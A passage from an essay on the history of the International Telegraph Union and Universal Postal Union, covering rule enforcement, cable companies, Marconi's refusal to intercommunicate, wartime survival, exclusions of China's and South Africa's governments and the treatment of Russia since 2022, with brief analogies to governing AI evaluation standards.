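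The members kept adjusting even these rules. In 1872, if words went missing between two offices and the receiving office had failed to check the word count, only that office was at fault, but by 1885 both were.

An administration that ignored the common rules could not hide it for long. Its telegrams arrived late or in the wrong form, or its monthly account disagreed with its neighbour's, and the records showed which office was responsible. The refunds were small. The greater burden was probably having to write regularly to irritated colleagues, whom the head of a telegraph service would meet at the next conference and whose cooperation he needed every day.

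However, the rules enforced themselves only when a breach damaged another member's service. Members had also promised to keep telegrams secret, but a government could copy foreign telegrams passing through its network, deliver them on time and pay its accounts in full without the other administrations finding out.

The telegraph convention of 1875 did not provide for arbitration when members disagreed about what a rule meant. The postal treaty of 1874 did, in Article 16. Each side picked a member with no interest in the matter, and the arbitrators decided by majority. If they were evenly divided, they picked another disinterested administration to help settle the dispute. The arbitrators were therefore other post offices, which knew the work and had to apply the same rule themselves. One case, in 1877, concerned a registered letter that someone had opened. The treaty provided compensation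 for lost registered letters, but an opened letter was not obviously lost. Arbitration depended on both sides accepting the result, because the Postal Union could not enforce awards or rules.

### Had the members given up sovereignty?

Lawyers disagreed about whether states had ceded part of their sovereignty by joining. There was a case that they had, since officials rather than parliaments wrote the rules, and an administration that missed a four-month deadline could be bound by a change it had never discussed.

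On paper, member states mostly kept control over the rules they followed. Revisions agreed at telegraph conferences needed every government's approval, and the two administrations that opposed urgent telegrams in 1875 were able to stay out although they had lost the vote. A single objection could stop a change between conferences, and any state could leave. In practice, members had less freedom to do things their own way, since a country that left would still have wanted to exchange telegrams with its neighbours.

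A more recent view, from the lawyer Franz Perrez, is that cooperation is part of what sovereignty means and so does not reduce it. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) applies this view to both unions, as possible models for separate settlements on Mars. His idea fits the unions' ordinary business well, because no government can provide an international telegram alone. It fits transit charges less well because one member's gain could be another's loss, as France knew in 1874.

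### Binding and voluntary rules today

ITU still has a founding treaty and separate regulations, but it now separates binding technical rules from voluntary ones. The Radio Regulations, which govern the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, bind all member states. Governments revise them at a conference every few years. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra report that the agenda for the next conference, in 2027, includes communications on and around the Moon. ITU also has binding regulations for international telecommunications, but its members split over a revision in 2012.

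Tacit acceptance still exists, but it takes longer. A state counts as having consented to a revision of the regulations if it has not announced its decision within 36 months of the revision's entry into force. When ITU's members vote by correspondence on admitting a country from outside the United Nations, the period is four months, as it was in 1872, but a member that does not reply counts as abstaining.

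Most of ITU's technical standards are recommendations, which are voluntary unless a member state makes them binding. They cover, for example, how telephone and data networks connect. Companies help write them but cannot vote. This work goes back to the Paris conference of 1925, where the Telegraph Union took on consultative committees for the telegraph and for long-distance telephone calls. ITU says both committees were created that year, though the telephone committee first met in 1924.

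The division makes sense because the two kinds of breach harm different parties. A transmitter on the wrong frequency can drown out a neighbouring country's aircraft or broadcasters, which cannot protect themselves by following the rules. A company that ignores a recommendation on network equipment mainly risks making products that do not work with anyone else's, so it has a commercial reason to comply and ITU does not need to oblige it.

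## What happened when the network belonged to private companies?

Most of the states that founded the Telegraph Union ran their own telegraphs, but in 1865 companies owned some of the lines, especially the undersea cables. Article 61 of the Paris convention committed each state to impose the common rules on these companies "as far as possible" and to seek lower rates from them. *The Formative Years of the Telegraph Union* (Fari, 2015) attributes the weakness of this promise to governments guarding their sovereignty. A country whose whole network was private could not join.

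### Britain buys its way in, America stays out

Britain was the main European country outside the Telegraph Union. By 1868 five large companies ran its inland telegraphs. BT's *Private telegraph companies* recounts how Frank Ives Scudamore, who campaigned on behalf of the Post Office to nationalise them, compared their errors, delays and prices unfavourably with those of the state services on the Continent. Parliament authorised the purchase in 1868, the Post Office took over the lines in 1870, and Britain joined the Union on 24 February 1871, according to ITU's membership list. Some histories give another year, but this date fits with Britain's vote at the Rome conference the next winter and the Post Office's adoption of the English translation catalogued as ITU's *The international telegraph convention revised at Rome 1872*.

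The United States kept its telegraphs private and at first stayed out of the Telegraph Union. Its date of entry depends on what counts as joining. ITU lists 1 July 1908, when the first international radio convention took effect. American delegates had signed that convention in 1906, and it applied ten articles of the telegraph convention to radio, including those on secrecy and on stopping dangerous messages. But the United States first bound itself to any of the Telegraph Union's rules in April 1912, when the Senate approved the radio convention. Müller's *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population* gives 1932, the year of the Madrid convention that created ITU. Even then the American government accepted only the radio regulations, and it did not accept the telegraph regulations until their 1949 revision.

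### Seats without votes

The British government had bought only the inland lines. Müller points out that the purchase freed about £8 million for investment in submarine cables, so the policy that brought Britain into the Union also strengthened the companies that the Union found hardest to control. Other governments were fairly content with private cables, because they did not like a foreign state landing a cable on their territory and a company seemed more neutral. In 1898 companies still owned almost 90 per cent of the long-distance cables.

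At Rome the members decided to let private telegraph companies attend their conferences. They had promised to enforce the rules on companies under their control, and such companies owned many important lines, as ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871-1872)* explains. The chair of each conference chose which companies to admit, and their representatives could join the discussion but not vote.

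The companies helped settle early on what counted as a word. Customers paid by the word, and ocean cables were expensive, so merchants ran several words together or used codebooks in which one invented word stood for a whole sentence. A manager of the Indo-European Telegraph Company complained of "words" with twenty letters or more that belonged to no known language. Both the companies and their customers wanted the Union to define a word. The St Petersburg limits of 1875, 15 letters in Europe and 10 elsewhere, suited the companies because most of the expensive cables ran outside Europe. "Responsibility" has 14 letters, so it counted as one word from Paris to Berlin and as two from London to New York.

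The Union did not control the cable companies' rates. In 1877 Patey, a senior official of the British Post Office who would preside over the next conference, told the companies that he would propose a general cut in rates, including those on cables beyond Europe. He said he could not let their dividends stand in the way. James Anderson, speaking for the Eastern group of cable companies, replied that the cut would cost the member states £579,382 a year in revenue. He added that British investors had put £22 million into cables and that there were 30,000 shareholders, many of whom could presumably vote.

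When the conference met in London in 1879, 35 of the 68 delegates came from governments and 30 from the cable companies. By then Patey had made peace with the companies. He dropped the proposal before anyone voted on it and told the companies he would even support higher rates outside Europe. The Daily News concluded that the conference had destroyed "any hope of cheap and popular international telegraphy".

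Anderson believed that a few messages at a high price paid better than many at a low one, but the evidence does not clearly support him. During a price war on the Atlantic in the early 1880s, the rate fell from 3 shillings a word to 2 and receipts rose, so customers must have sent over 50% more words. But the companies preferred a safe income, and from 1888 until after the First World War the usual Atlantic rate was a shilling a word. At the Berlin conference of 1885, the reformer and newspaper owner Henniker Heaton, representing Tasmania, obtained cheaper telegrams between Britain and Australia. After that he mostly gave up on the Union and campaigned for governments to own the cables.

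Müller thinks it is unclear whether governments wanted a system that favoured the companies or gave in to lobbying. Patey's retreat looks like the result of lobbying, but the member states also took a share of the charges and had their own reasons to fear a cut in them. Having no vote even helped the companies when customers complained about the rules on words, because the Indo-European manager could answer that the Union had made them and the companies could not vote.

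### Marconi's refusal

Cable companies and states quarrelled over price, but both wanted the lines to connect. Guglielmo Marconi's radio company, based in London, did not want to connect at all. It supplied ships and coastal stations with apparatus that sent Morse signals without wires, which a ship could use to announce its arrival, pass on its passengers' telegrams and call for help. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, ran coastal stations that reported the movements of ships. It had agreed to use only Marconi's apparatus and not to let its stations communicate with ships that carried another make. These stations did not answer calls from such ships, according to a German complaint in the minutes printed as ITU's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903).

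Refusing to answer ships that carried a rival's equipment made commercial sense for Marconi's company. Suppose that it has 40 coastal stations on a shipping route and a rival has 5. If each station answers only its own make, a shipowner will choose Marconi even if the rival's equipment is cheaper and works better. If every station has to answer every ship, the owner can choose on price and quality, and the company with the most stations loses its advantage. The company's defenders could reply that it had built the 40 stations at its own expense and that the rival's customers would be using them.

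### Berlin, 1903

Germany invited eight other delegations to Berlin in August 1903 to discuss the problem. Reinhold Sydow, the postal official who presided, argued that the technology was too young for anyone to know which system was best, and that a monopoly would hamper shipping and slow invention. He proposed that coastal stations should exchange messages with any ship, whatever its apparatus, and that common rules should limit interference. Germany also had a commercial interest in the proposal, since German firms were among Marconi's chief rivals.

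J. C. Lamb of the British Post Office had two objections, one legal and one about fairness. The Post Office's monopoly did not cover radio messages to ships beyond territorial waters, so companies could set up stations in Britain without accepting any conditions unless Parliament changed the law. Lamb also thought that a company that had spent heavily on its stations should not have to open them to every competitor for nothing, and suggested that it might charge more for messages from ships with another system. He accepted that stations should answer any ship in distress and any warship, as far as this was technically possible.

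The Italian navy had adopted Marconi's system, and the Italian delegates were more hostile. Lieutenant Luigi Solari argued that communication between different makes of apparatus would always be unreliable, and proposed that everyone adopt the best system for the time being. He said he had no fixed preference, but he praised Marconi's results and doubted that any other system could match them. His colleague Commander Cardarelli was willing to admit several systems if an international commission judged that they met a standard, such as reliable communication over 300 to 400 kilometres. The French delegate, Bordelongue, asked what counted as working well and who would decide. He thought a commission would complicate matters unnecessarily, because each government could be trusted to choose equipment that worked with everyone else's. The other delegates did not take up the idea of an international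 test.

The delegates had no power to bind their governments, and the final protocol of 13 August was only a proposal for a later treaty. It required coastal stations to exchange telegrams with ships whatever system the ships used, to give priority to calls for help and to avoid interfering with other stations as far as possible. It did not cover communication between ships, which the Germans and the Americans thought impossible to police. Germany, Austria, Hungary, Spain, France, Russia and the United States signed. Britain and Italy made reservations instead. Italy could not agree to publish technical details because its contract with Marconi required it to keep them secret.

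### Berlin, 1906

Britain's legal objection soon disappeared. The Wireless Telegraph Act of 1904 gave the postmaster general control over radio in the United Kingdom, so the government could now attach conditions to a company's right to operate.

The full conference opened in Berlin on 3 October 1906 with delegates from 27 countries, counting Austria and Hungary separately. It was not an official conference of the Telegraph Union, as ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* notes, although the participants gave the administrative work to the Union's International Bureau in Bern. The main source on the bargaining is *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), a report by the American ambassador, who was one of his country's delegates and gives them much of the credit.

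Article 3 of the draft extended the 1903 proposal by requiring ship and coastal stations to exchange telegrams with each other, whatever system they used. Britain had the vote postponed until the end. The Americans answered the technical objection with evidence from their navy, which had been running eight different systems on its ships and coasts. In three years of experiments, it had found that the systems could work together and that a combination of parts from several did better than any one alone. The navy was hardly neutral, but it bought all eight systems and had no reason to claim falsely that they worked together. The conference adopted the article unchanged.

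The Americans then asked for the same duty between one ship and another, a duty they had opposed three years earlier. For a while no other country supported them, and the chief British delegate told them Britain would fight them "tooth and nail". Britain next offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property, and Germany proposed adding messages about navigation. The Americans refused both compromises and won the vote almost unanimously.

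By then Britain was close to walking out, because the British government had its own contracts with Marconi. The other delegates kept it in by dividing the rules among several documents:

- The convention contained the duty between ship and shore, and all 27 countries signed it. It was to take effect on 1 July 1908.
- A supplementary agreement contained the duty between ships. Twenty-one countries signed it, but Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not.
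- A final protocol let a government exempt particular coastal stations if it opened others nearby that served every ship. Eighteen countries declared at once that they would not use this right. The protocol also recorded that Italy could not ratify until its contracts with Marconi ended or it had negotiated an earlier date.

The delegates also foresaw that someone might invent a system that could not communicate with the existing ones. The protocol allowed such a system if the incompatibility came from its nature, but not if the maker had added a device just to prevent communication. This rule left room for invention without giving Marconi an easy way round Article 3, though an inspector might have found it hard to tell inherent incompatibility from deliberate blocking.

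### London, 1912

Britain ratified the convention, and in 1909 the Post Office bought Marconi's British coastal stations, which put most of the stations in dispute under state control. In 1911 Marconi's Belgian associate and the German firm Telefunken formed a joint company to operate radio on German merchant ships. Marconi's refusal to exchange messages with rival systems was therefore already breaking down when the Titanic sank on 15 April 1912.

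When the Titanic sank, the next radio conference was already due to meet in London that June, as the proposals that ITU has scanned show, so the disaster probably doesn't deserve the credit for ending the refusal. The Californian, a ship close enough to have helped, missed the distress call because its only operator had gone to bed, not because of rival systems. It carried Marconi apparatus, as did the Carpathia, which rescued the survivors and whose operator happened to still be listening.

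The London conference opened seven weeks after the sinking, and the disaster most clearly affected the rules for keeping watch. The new regulations required first-class ships to listen at all hours. Second-class ships had to listen during their service hours and for the first ten minutes of each remaining hour. Both classes needed an emergency transmitter that could work for at least six hours. The delegates also moved the duty of ships to communicate with one another, whatever make of apparatus they used, from the supplementary agreement into Article 3 of the convention. Britain and Italy signed, and when the convention took effect on 1 July 1913, its parties no longer had a treaty that let their ships refuse.

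The refusal ended in stages. The duty between ship and shore applied from July 1908 among the countries that had ratified by then, and the duty between ships did not become general until 1913, ten years after the Germans first raised the problem. The sinking of the Titanic probably made it harder to object at the last stage, but governments had already won most of the argument.

### Why governments could impose the rule

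A company needed a government's permission to build a coastal station on its territory, and ships sailed under a national flag. In Article 1 of the 1906 convention, governments promised to impose the rules on private companies they allowed to run stations on shore or on their ships. A coastal station could refuse to transmit to a ship from a country outside the convention, so a shipowner could not safely escape the rules by changing flags. In 1903 Britain said it could promise nothing because it had no power to license stations. Five years later it had that power and was applying the rule to the company it had defended.

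Licensing is only part of the explanation, because the cable companies also needed permission to land their cables and still kept control of their rates. Few governments had an alternative to the cable companies, an advantage Marconi lacked. A new cable cost about £2 million, and four groups had divided the world among them. In radio, Germany and the United States could buy from several makers, and a rule that opened Marconi's stations helped those makers. The radio rule also required less of Marconi than Patey had asked of the cable firms. Marconi's stations still charged for the messages they carried, though governments had to approve the rates. The rule's opponents also got exemptions and time for their contracts to run out.

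Navies also mattered, but they wanted different things. The American navy used many systems and did not want to depend on one supplier. Its officers complained that commercial stations drowned out official messages. In a memorandum for the president, reproduced on earlyradiohistory.us, Rear Admiral Robley Evans singled out the Marconi stations for not giving way to official messages and for continuing to interrupt them. Italy's navy relied on Marconi alone, and its officers spoke against the rule in Berlin.

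Radio was thus a subject that admirals cared about, and governments still agreed on binding rules for it within ten years. This counts against the idea that only dull subjects can be regulated internationally. But the navies accepted the rules partly because few applied to them. Article 21 of the 1906 convention left governments free to run their naval and military stations as they wished, except that these had to answer distress calls and avoid disturbing other stations. Article 7 also let governments install special devices at public stations without publishing the details. The convention regulated commercial radio, where the leading navies wanted order, and hardly touched the military radio they wanted to keep secret. The most advanced AI is also built by private companies, and governments that want them to follow a common evaluation standard would probably need something like the coastal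 licence, a permission that no developer can do without.

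## How did the unions survive wars and political quarrels?

Both the telegraph and postal unions still exist after two world wars. In each war the organisation continued, with an office, a budget and members, and administrations went on applying most of the common rules, at least with their allies and with neutral countries. Ordinary service between countries that were fighting each other largely stopped.

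### 1870 to 1871

The Telegraph Union was five years old when France went to war with Prussia and its German allies. German troops cut the telegraph lines into Paris during the siege, and the French sent letters out by balloon. The Union survived easily. Its members met in Rome in December 1871, less than a year after the armistice, and both France and Germany took part.

The Franco-Prussian War delayed the founding of the Postal Union. Heinrich von Stephan had sketched a plan for the union in 1868, and he returned to it in a 12-point memorandum in 1873. The historian Sabrina Proschmann argues in *Creating the 'New Europe' through Postal Services* (2022) that the Bern conference was possible only because France had lost the war. In her account, a postal agreement between France and Germany in 1872 signalled the end of French resistance. Her claim may be too strong, because the French delegates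 abstained from every vote in Bern and refused to sign. The defeat probably weakened France's power to block a union more than its wish to do so.

### 1914 to 1925

The First World War stopped the unions' meetings. The seventh postal congress had been due in 1911, but Spain, the host, had asked to delay it until 1914, according to an official report in the National Library of New Zealand. It opened in Madrid on 1 October 1920, with 165 delegates. Telegraph officials had planned to meet in Paris in 1915, but ITU lists no telegraph conference between Lisbon in 1908 and Paris in 1925.

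The offices in Bern stayed open. In December 1915 the Telegraph Union's Bureau even published a history of the Union's first fifty years, *L'Union télégraphique internationale (1865-1915)*.

Direct service between enemies ended almost at once. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain entered the war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Ordinary post between the two sides also stopped, although some private letters still travelled through neutral countries. The travel firm Thomas Cook, for example, forwarded letters between Britain and Germany through the Netherlands, and censors on both sides could read them.

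Censorship also affected neutral countries. Britain searched mailbags taken from neutral ships, and the United States protested in 1916. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in a coded telegram. Germany sent it over an American diplomatic line that ran through London, where British intelligence copied and deciphered it despite the telegraph convention's promise of secrecy.

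Prisoners' mail was the main exception. The Hague rules on land warfare, revised in 1907, exempted prisoners' letters, money orders and parcels from postage in the countries they came from, went to and passed through. Much of the mail for French and German prisoners went through Switzerland, whose post office carried it free. Censors still read it. The service continued between enemies because their governments had agreed on it in advance and each side held prisoners from the other.

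The rules survived the war less well than the offices did. According to Proschmann, the war disrupted postal exchange so badly that members could no longer keep rates uniform. She adds that the Postal Union's paralysis encouraged neighbouring countries to form smaller unions, such as the Nordic one of 1919.

Nobody had to found the unions again after the First World War. Article 283 of the Treaty of Versailles put the postal and telegraph conventions back into effect between Germany and the victors. In Madrid, postal delegates revised the 1906 convention instead of writing a new one. Turkey, which had been on the losing side, signed alongside new countries such as Czechoslovakia. When telegraph officials met in 1925, they attached their new regulations to the St Petersburg convention of 1875, as ITU notes.

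### Rules that could stop and start

One reason governments did not cancel the treaties when they went to war is that the treaties allowed them to do most of what they wanted. A government could stop private telegrams that it thought dangerous, and it could suspend the international telegraph service for as long as it liked, either completely or only on certain lines or for certain kinds of message. Postal administrations could also suspend their service in an emergency. A government could therefore cut off telegrams to an enemy under the treaty, without leaving the union. These measures hurt the people who wanted to send messages. ITU's constitution still allows governments to stop private telegrams and to suspend service.

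It also helped that the unions did not regulate the content of messages. The postal rules covered weights, prices and the handling of mail, so a censor could open a letter without breaking them. The historian Richard John argues in Brendebach, Herzer and Tworek's *International Organizations and the Media in the Nineteenth and Twentieth Centuries* (2018) that rules about the content of the mail would almost certainly have drawn the Postal Union into moral disputes with its members.

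The rules also stayed in force without regular meetings, because the convention of 1875 had no end date. Clerks had the printed regulations, and neighbouring administrations could settle their accounts directly, so two countries at peace could continue as before while the rest of Europe fought.

The small offices that circulated notices among members were both in neutral Switzerland, under the supervision of the Swiss government. The Postal Union's office had a director and a handful of assistants, and until 1966 the director was always a prominent Swiss public figure. John describes Switzerland's role as deliberate, because after the upheavals of 1848 its government wanted to be known as Europe's honest broker, and hosting international organisations helped. Herren likewise calls it politically significant that Switzerland attracted a second union to Bern.

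The members understood the value of a neutral site. In 1900 the German post office proposed a monument for the Postal Union's 25th anniversary, largely to honour von Stephan and his German colleagues. The other postal officials accepted, but specified that it would stand in Bern, to keep it out of Berlin, and asked the Swiss government to run the design competition.

Neutrality had limits during the Second World War. Censors opened the Postal Union's own mail, and its office asked the Swiss foreign ministry for special protection. Both sides tried to use the organisations in Switzerland for their own purposes, and foreign governments read the offices' decisions as signs of Swiss policy.

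### The postal union of 1942

The Postal Union's trouble with Nazi Germany began before the war. At the congress in Buenos Aires in April and May 1939, the German delegates claimed to represent the parts of Czechoslovakia that Germany had annexed, but the draft agreement still treated those parts as an independent country. Germany, Italy, Spain and Hungary did not sign, and in effect left the Union. Proschmann reports that the German post office opposed leaving but that Hitler had ordered it.

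Germany had refused to sign the congress's agreement, but its post office then applied the new terms in its dealings with countries that were not hostile. Those terms included a cut in the basic letter rate from 25 centimes to 20.

When war came, the Postal Union's office was reduced to distributing information and supplies such as stamp collections and reply coupons, which let a sender pay for an answer from abroad. Telegraph and telephone officials postponed a conference they had planned for Rome in 1942. They held none between Cairo in 1938 and Paris in 1949, according to ITU's *International Telegraph and Telephone Conference (Paris, 1949)*. Ordinary letters between enemy countries again depended on neutral intermediaries, and prisoners' mail again travelled free.

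Germany and Italy used the gap to build their own union. In October 1942, 14 administrations from 13 countries founded the European Postal and Telecommunications Union in Vienna. Apart from San Marino, a tiny state inside Italy, the other members were allied with the Axis powers or under their control. They included Finland, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Hungary and Romania. Switzerland, Spain, Turkey and the Vatican sent observers. The Swiss knew that Germany would use their presence for propaganda, and they tried to limit the damage by making decisions on technical grounds alone.

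The founders had little to invent because decades of work in the Postal Union had already settled the sizes and weight categories of letters and the way offices kept accounts. The new body described itself as a restricted union, a closer arrangement between some members that the Postal Union's treaty permitted. The historian Léonard Laborie, whose work Proschmann discusses, identifies two main innovations. The members adopted a single set of terms for letters and telegrams across their territory, and they abolished the charge for carrying each other's mail in transit, as von Stephan had wanted to do in 1873.

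Historians disagree about what kind of organisation this was. Rudi Keil, who wrote in East Germany in 1959, treated it as an instrument of German expansion. Laborie and Christian Henrich-Franke point out that many of the same experts worked together before, during and after the war, and they ask whether the union made postal services more European or just more German. Proschmann finds that Germany strongly dominated the postal standards but that other administrations had some room to bargain. The French post office, which Germany at first kept out, made matters difficult by insisting on French as the official language and the gold franc as the unit of account, both of which the Postal Union used. The Vienna congress impressed the Danish director general, and Denmark hosted a committee meeting in 1943. Denmark left the union as soon as it was liberated in 1945.

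The union achieved little in practice. Its postal and telecommunications committees each met once, and the second congress, planned for 1943 and then for 1944, never took place. But the episode suggests that technical rules can survive without goodwill between countries. Postal officials could carry the same rules from a union of equals into one that an occupying power had organised, and many seem to have found the work familiar.

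### China's seat and South Africa's exclusion

After 1945 the hardest quarrels were about who could sit in the meetings. From 1949 two governments claimed to represent China, the People's Republic in Beijing and the Republic of China, which had retreated to Taiwan. The Postal Union seated Beijing's delegate at a committee meeting in 1950 but later went back to seating Taipei's. ITU stayed with Taipei throughout. The unions settled the question only after the United Nations General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing in October 1971. The Postal Union did the same in April 1972 and ITU in May.

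For about two decades, the government that ran the post and telegraphs in China, the world's most populous country, had no vote on the common rules. Taiwan has been in that position since 1972. Letters still travel to and from the island in the standard formats, so a postal service without a seat can follow the rules, but it has no say in changing them.

Both unions excluded South Africa because of apartheid. In 1973 the ITU conference barred its government from all ITU conferences and meetings, though the country remained a member on paper. The Postal Union expelled it at the Rio de Janeiro congress of 1979. Post offices and telephone companies elsewhere kept exchanging letters and calls with the country, so the government lost its standing and its vote, but its citizens could still communicate with people abroad. South Africa returned to full participation in both unions in 1994, after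 white minority rule ended.

### Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the unions faced a similar choice and imposed a milder penalty. They kept Russia as a member but voted its officials out of leading positions.

ITU acted first. In March 2022 its members voted by secret ballot to keep Russians out of leading posts in its standards work. A former American regulator told Communications Daily (2022) that Russia's usual allies found it difficult to support Russia during the invasion. Russian experts could still contribute to the technical work.

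Later that month ITU's Council, the 48 member states that oversee the organisation between its main conferences, debated a resolution on Ukraine. ITU's *Summary Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (2022) records their argument over whether a technical body should name an aggressor. France presented the draft, which 46 member states supported. Russia said that it could accept help for Ukraine's networks, but not a text that mentioned Russia or the General Assembly's resolution on the invasion. China's delegate said that ITU should act by consensus and avoid political stances. ITU's legal adviser replied that earlier resolutions had also cited the General Assembly.

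The chairman, from the United Arab Emirates, ruled that the Council had adopted the text. Russia asked for a secret ballot on his ruling, which needed the support of two other members, but none supported it. Russia also objected to the wording of the question and said it would not take part. The Council upheld the ruling by a show of hands, with 28 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions.

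The resolution, ITU's *Assistance and support to Ukraine for rebuilding their telecommunication sector* (2022), was modest. It instructed ITU's officials to monitor Ukraine's needs, assess the war's effect on ITU's programmes and find money for assistance. It cited the General Assembly's condemnation of Russia but imposed no penalty. Even the assessment led to a dispute. The Kyiv Post reported that, seven months into the invasion, the European Union wrote to the United Nations to demand its publication, because there were signs that the report was ready but ITU had not released it.

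The Postal Union made a similar choice in May 2022. Russia and Britain co-chaired its Customs Group, which works on how international mail passes through customs, and thirty-five countries proposed removing Russia as co-chair. Their draft, UPU's *Co-chair position in the Customs Group* (2022), made the moral argument that leadership is "a privilege, and not a right". It also made a practical one, that many members would refuse to work with a Russian chair, which would put the group's programme at risk. The proposal passed with 51 per cent in favour, 13 per cent against and 36 per cent abstaining, according to *Russia's postal blockade has gone international* (2022), by Ukraine's post office, Ukrposhta.

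The Postal Union's other governing council also voted that month to help rebuild Ukraine's postal service. In the resolution, the council reminded members to carry mail for prisoners of war and interned civilians free of charge, the old exception for enemies' mail. Russia then presented a broader resolution on aid to any country hit by disaster or conflict, and the members passed it too, as the UPU reported.

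European organisations were much harsher. The European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations suspended Russia and Belarus indefinitely from 18 March 2022, with 34 responses in favour and one abstention (Access Partnership, *CEPT Suspends Membership of Russian Federation and Belarus*). PostEurop, the association of European postal operators, suspended both countries' post offices in June, and its members unanimously extended the suspension that autumn (PostEurop, 2022).

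The difference was probably a matter of votes. Most European governments agreed about the war, while more than a third of the votes on the Customs Group were abstentions. Expelling Russia from a worldwide union would have been a far larger step, and supporters of expulsion would have had to win over governments that had abstained even on a committee chair. South Africa had fewer supporters in the 1970s, and recently independent states had become a majority of the members.

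The milder penalty lasted through later elections. In autumn 2022 the Russian candidate for ITU secretary-general won only 25 votes against the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. Russia also missed a seat on the Council, finishing sixth in a contest for five regional places, according to ITU's *Élections*. At the 2025 postal congress in Dubai, Russia and Belarus lost elections for seats on the Postal Union's governing councils, and Ukraine won seats on both, according to UNN's *Ukraine elected to governing bodies of Universal Postal Union*.

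In November 2025, however, a conference of ITU's development branch appointed three Russians to leading posts for 2026 to 2029. When a region has agreed on its candidates, members usually accept them without a vote, but this time they insisted on one. This account comes from RCC, a regional communications body to which Russia belongs, and presents the result as a success for Russia.

A year later Russia lost again. At ITU's conference in Doha on 16 November 2026, Russia's candidate for the Radio Regulations Board, which oversees compliance with the rules on radio frequencies, received 58 votes. The winners, from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, received 111 and 70 votes. Russia also failed to win a Council seat, with 72 votes, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). But 72 countries are more than a third of ITU's 194 members. Diplomats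 told Reuters, in a report The Moscow Times carried, that some governments wanted normal relations with Moscow again and were reluctant to oppose it openly.

### The price of staying together

Russia's case shows that a union of nearly all countries cannot easily punish a member, because the others need its network and many do not want to take sides. Keeping Russia in meant that mail and telecommunications rules still covered its territory, but also that Ukraine's delegates had to keep sitting in meetings with the government whose forces were destroying Ukraine's telecommunications.

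The suspension clauses made a similar trade, keeping governments in the unions by letting them cut off or read their own citizens' messages when they chose. When ordinary senders most needed protection, the common rules gave them very little apart from the prisoners' exemption, which governments had also written into the laws of war.

Telegraph officials also went 17 years without revising their regulations, and postal delegates went 14 years without a new convention. This did limited harm, because a rule on how to count words or weigh letters was still usable after a long war. Evaluation standards for AI would go out of date much sooner, because developers release new models within months of each other. A test that distinguished strong systems from weak ones at the start of a crisis might be useless by the end of it. An AI body with a small neutral office and a generous suspension clause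 might well survive a long quarrel between its members, but somebody would need to keep revising its standards in the meantime.

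## Did the unions succeed because their work was uncontroversial?

Admirers of the two unions often say the unions succeeded because their work was dull. In their account, few politicians cared how many letters counted as one word in a telegram or how much a posted letter could weigh, so governments left these questions to experts, who agreed easily. Political scientists use the term salience for how much attention governments and the public give a subject and how much they think is at stake. If low salience explains the unions' success, their methods may be of little use for subjects that presidents argue about.

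### The case for leaving it to experts

A phrase from Leonard Woolf's *International Government* (1916) sums up this view. Woolf, an English writer looking for ways to prevent another war, said the Postal Union had had "a forty years' history of placid obscurity". During those years governments had given up control of their foreign mail almost without noticing. In theory a government could refuse to ratify a new convention, but post offices put each one into effect without waiting for ratification. Woolf thought a junior clerk who stopped to read the papers he signed would understand better than a diplomat how much states depended on one another.

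The political theorist David Mitrany built a general theory, functionalism, on the same idea. In *A Working Peace System* (1943) he proposed that states hand particular tasks to separate international bodies, and that each body's form should depend on its task. Railways might need a continental organisation, shipping an intercontinental one, and aviation a worldwide one. States would not have to agree on a constitution first. Mitrany hoped that people who cooperated on one task would want to cooperate on the next, until war between their countries made little sense. The postal and telegraph unions are the standard early examples of functionalism.

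The Postal Union still describes itself this way. UPU's *Technical multilateralism and the Universal Postal Union* (2026), an article by a veteran national delegate, contrasts the Union with the United Nations Security Council, where states argue about power and ideology. The Postal Union looks after the "plumbing" of the world order, and most of its questions concern only the post. The delegate credits the founders with separating how countries exchange mail from why they do so, and advises today's members to "stick to our lane". Avaria adds that the delegates of 1874 became friends during their weeks together in Bern and kept in touch by letter, which made hard questions easier to settle later.

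### Form and content

Richard John, in his chapter of the volume by Brendebach and colleagues, argues that the Postal Union's obscurity was largely intentional. Its officials wanted the public to see them as experts without a political agenda, because they expected to lose their independence if the great powers began to fight over their decisions. Apart from a monthly trade magazine in three languages, they spent little on explaining their work.

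The unions also chose what to regulate. The postal union set standards for the form of the mail, down to the colours of the most common stamps, which from 1897 were green for postcards, red for domestic letters and blue for letters sent abroad. It left the regulation of content to each member government, including those that censored their subjects' letters.

When disputes broke out, the press mostly missed them. In 1897 William Mulock, the Canadian postmaster general, asked the Postal Union's congress in Washington to lower the basic international letter rate. The congress refused, and he obtained a cheaper rate within the British Empire the following year. American newspapers covering the congress wrote about the delegates' medals and silk robes. In 1940 the novelist H. G. Wells claimed he had never met a professional politician who knew anything about the Union.

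F. H. Williamson, a British postal official, wrote in 1930 that the obscurity of the international post was the direct result of its efficiency. If he was right, the Postal Union's low profile was partly a result of its success, since people seldom think about a service that works. Its low profile in 1930 is therefore weak evidence that a low profile had made it succeed.

### Quarrels that few people noticed

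Woolf rejected the idea that postal cooperation was easy because the members' interests were the same. British and German interests, he wrote, were no more identical in the Postal Union than at the Algeciras conference of 1906, where the powers had quarrelled over Morocco. The members constantly disagreed but kept reaching compromises, and Woolf thought diplomats could learn from that.

Members fought hardest over transit charges. Small countries away from the main routes, such as Persia and many South American republics, wanted transit to be free because they paid to send mail through other countries and earned almost nothing from mail passing through their own. The countries with the busiest railways and shipping lines wanted to keep the charges. The large countries won, though the charges stayed moderate. They also had a procedural advantage, because committees did most of the work of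 a congress and the great powers almost always had seats on them. When the smaller states protested at the Rome congress of 1906, the members agreed that every administration could sit on at least one committee at each congress.

Persia also complained about the cost of delivering Bibles. British and American Christians posted large numbers of them there, but Persians did not post Korans back. Each country kept the postage it collected, so Persia, which had no railways, had to hire camels to deliver the Bibles without being paid. After an eloquent speech by its delegate, the members let Persia collect 5 centimes from the recipient of each piece of printed matter from abroad.

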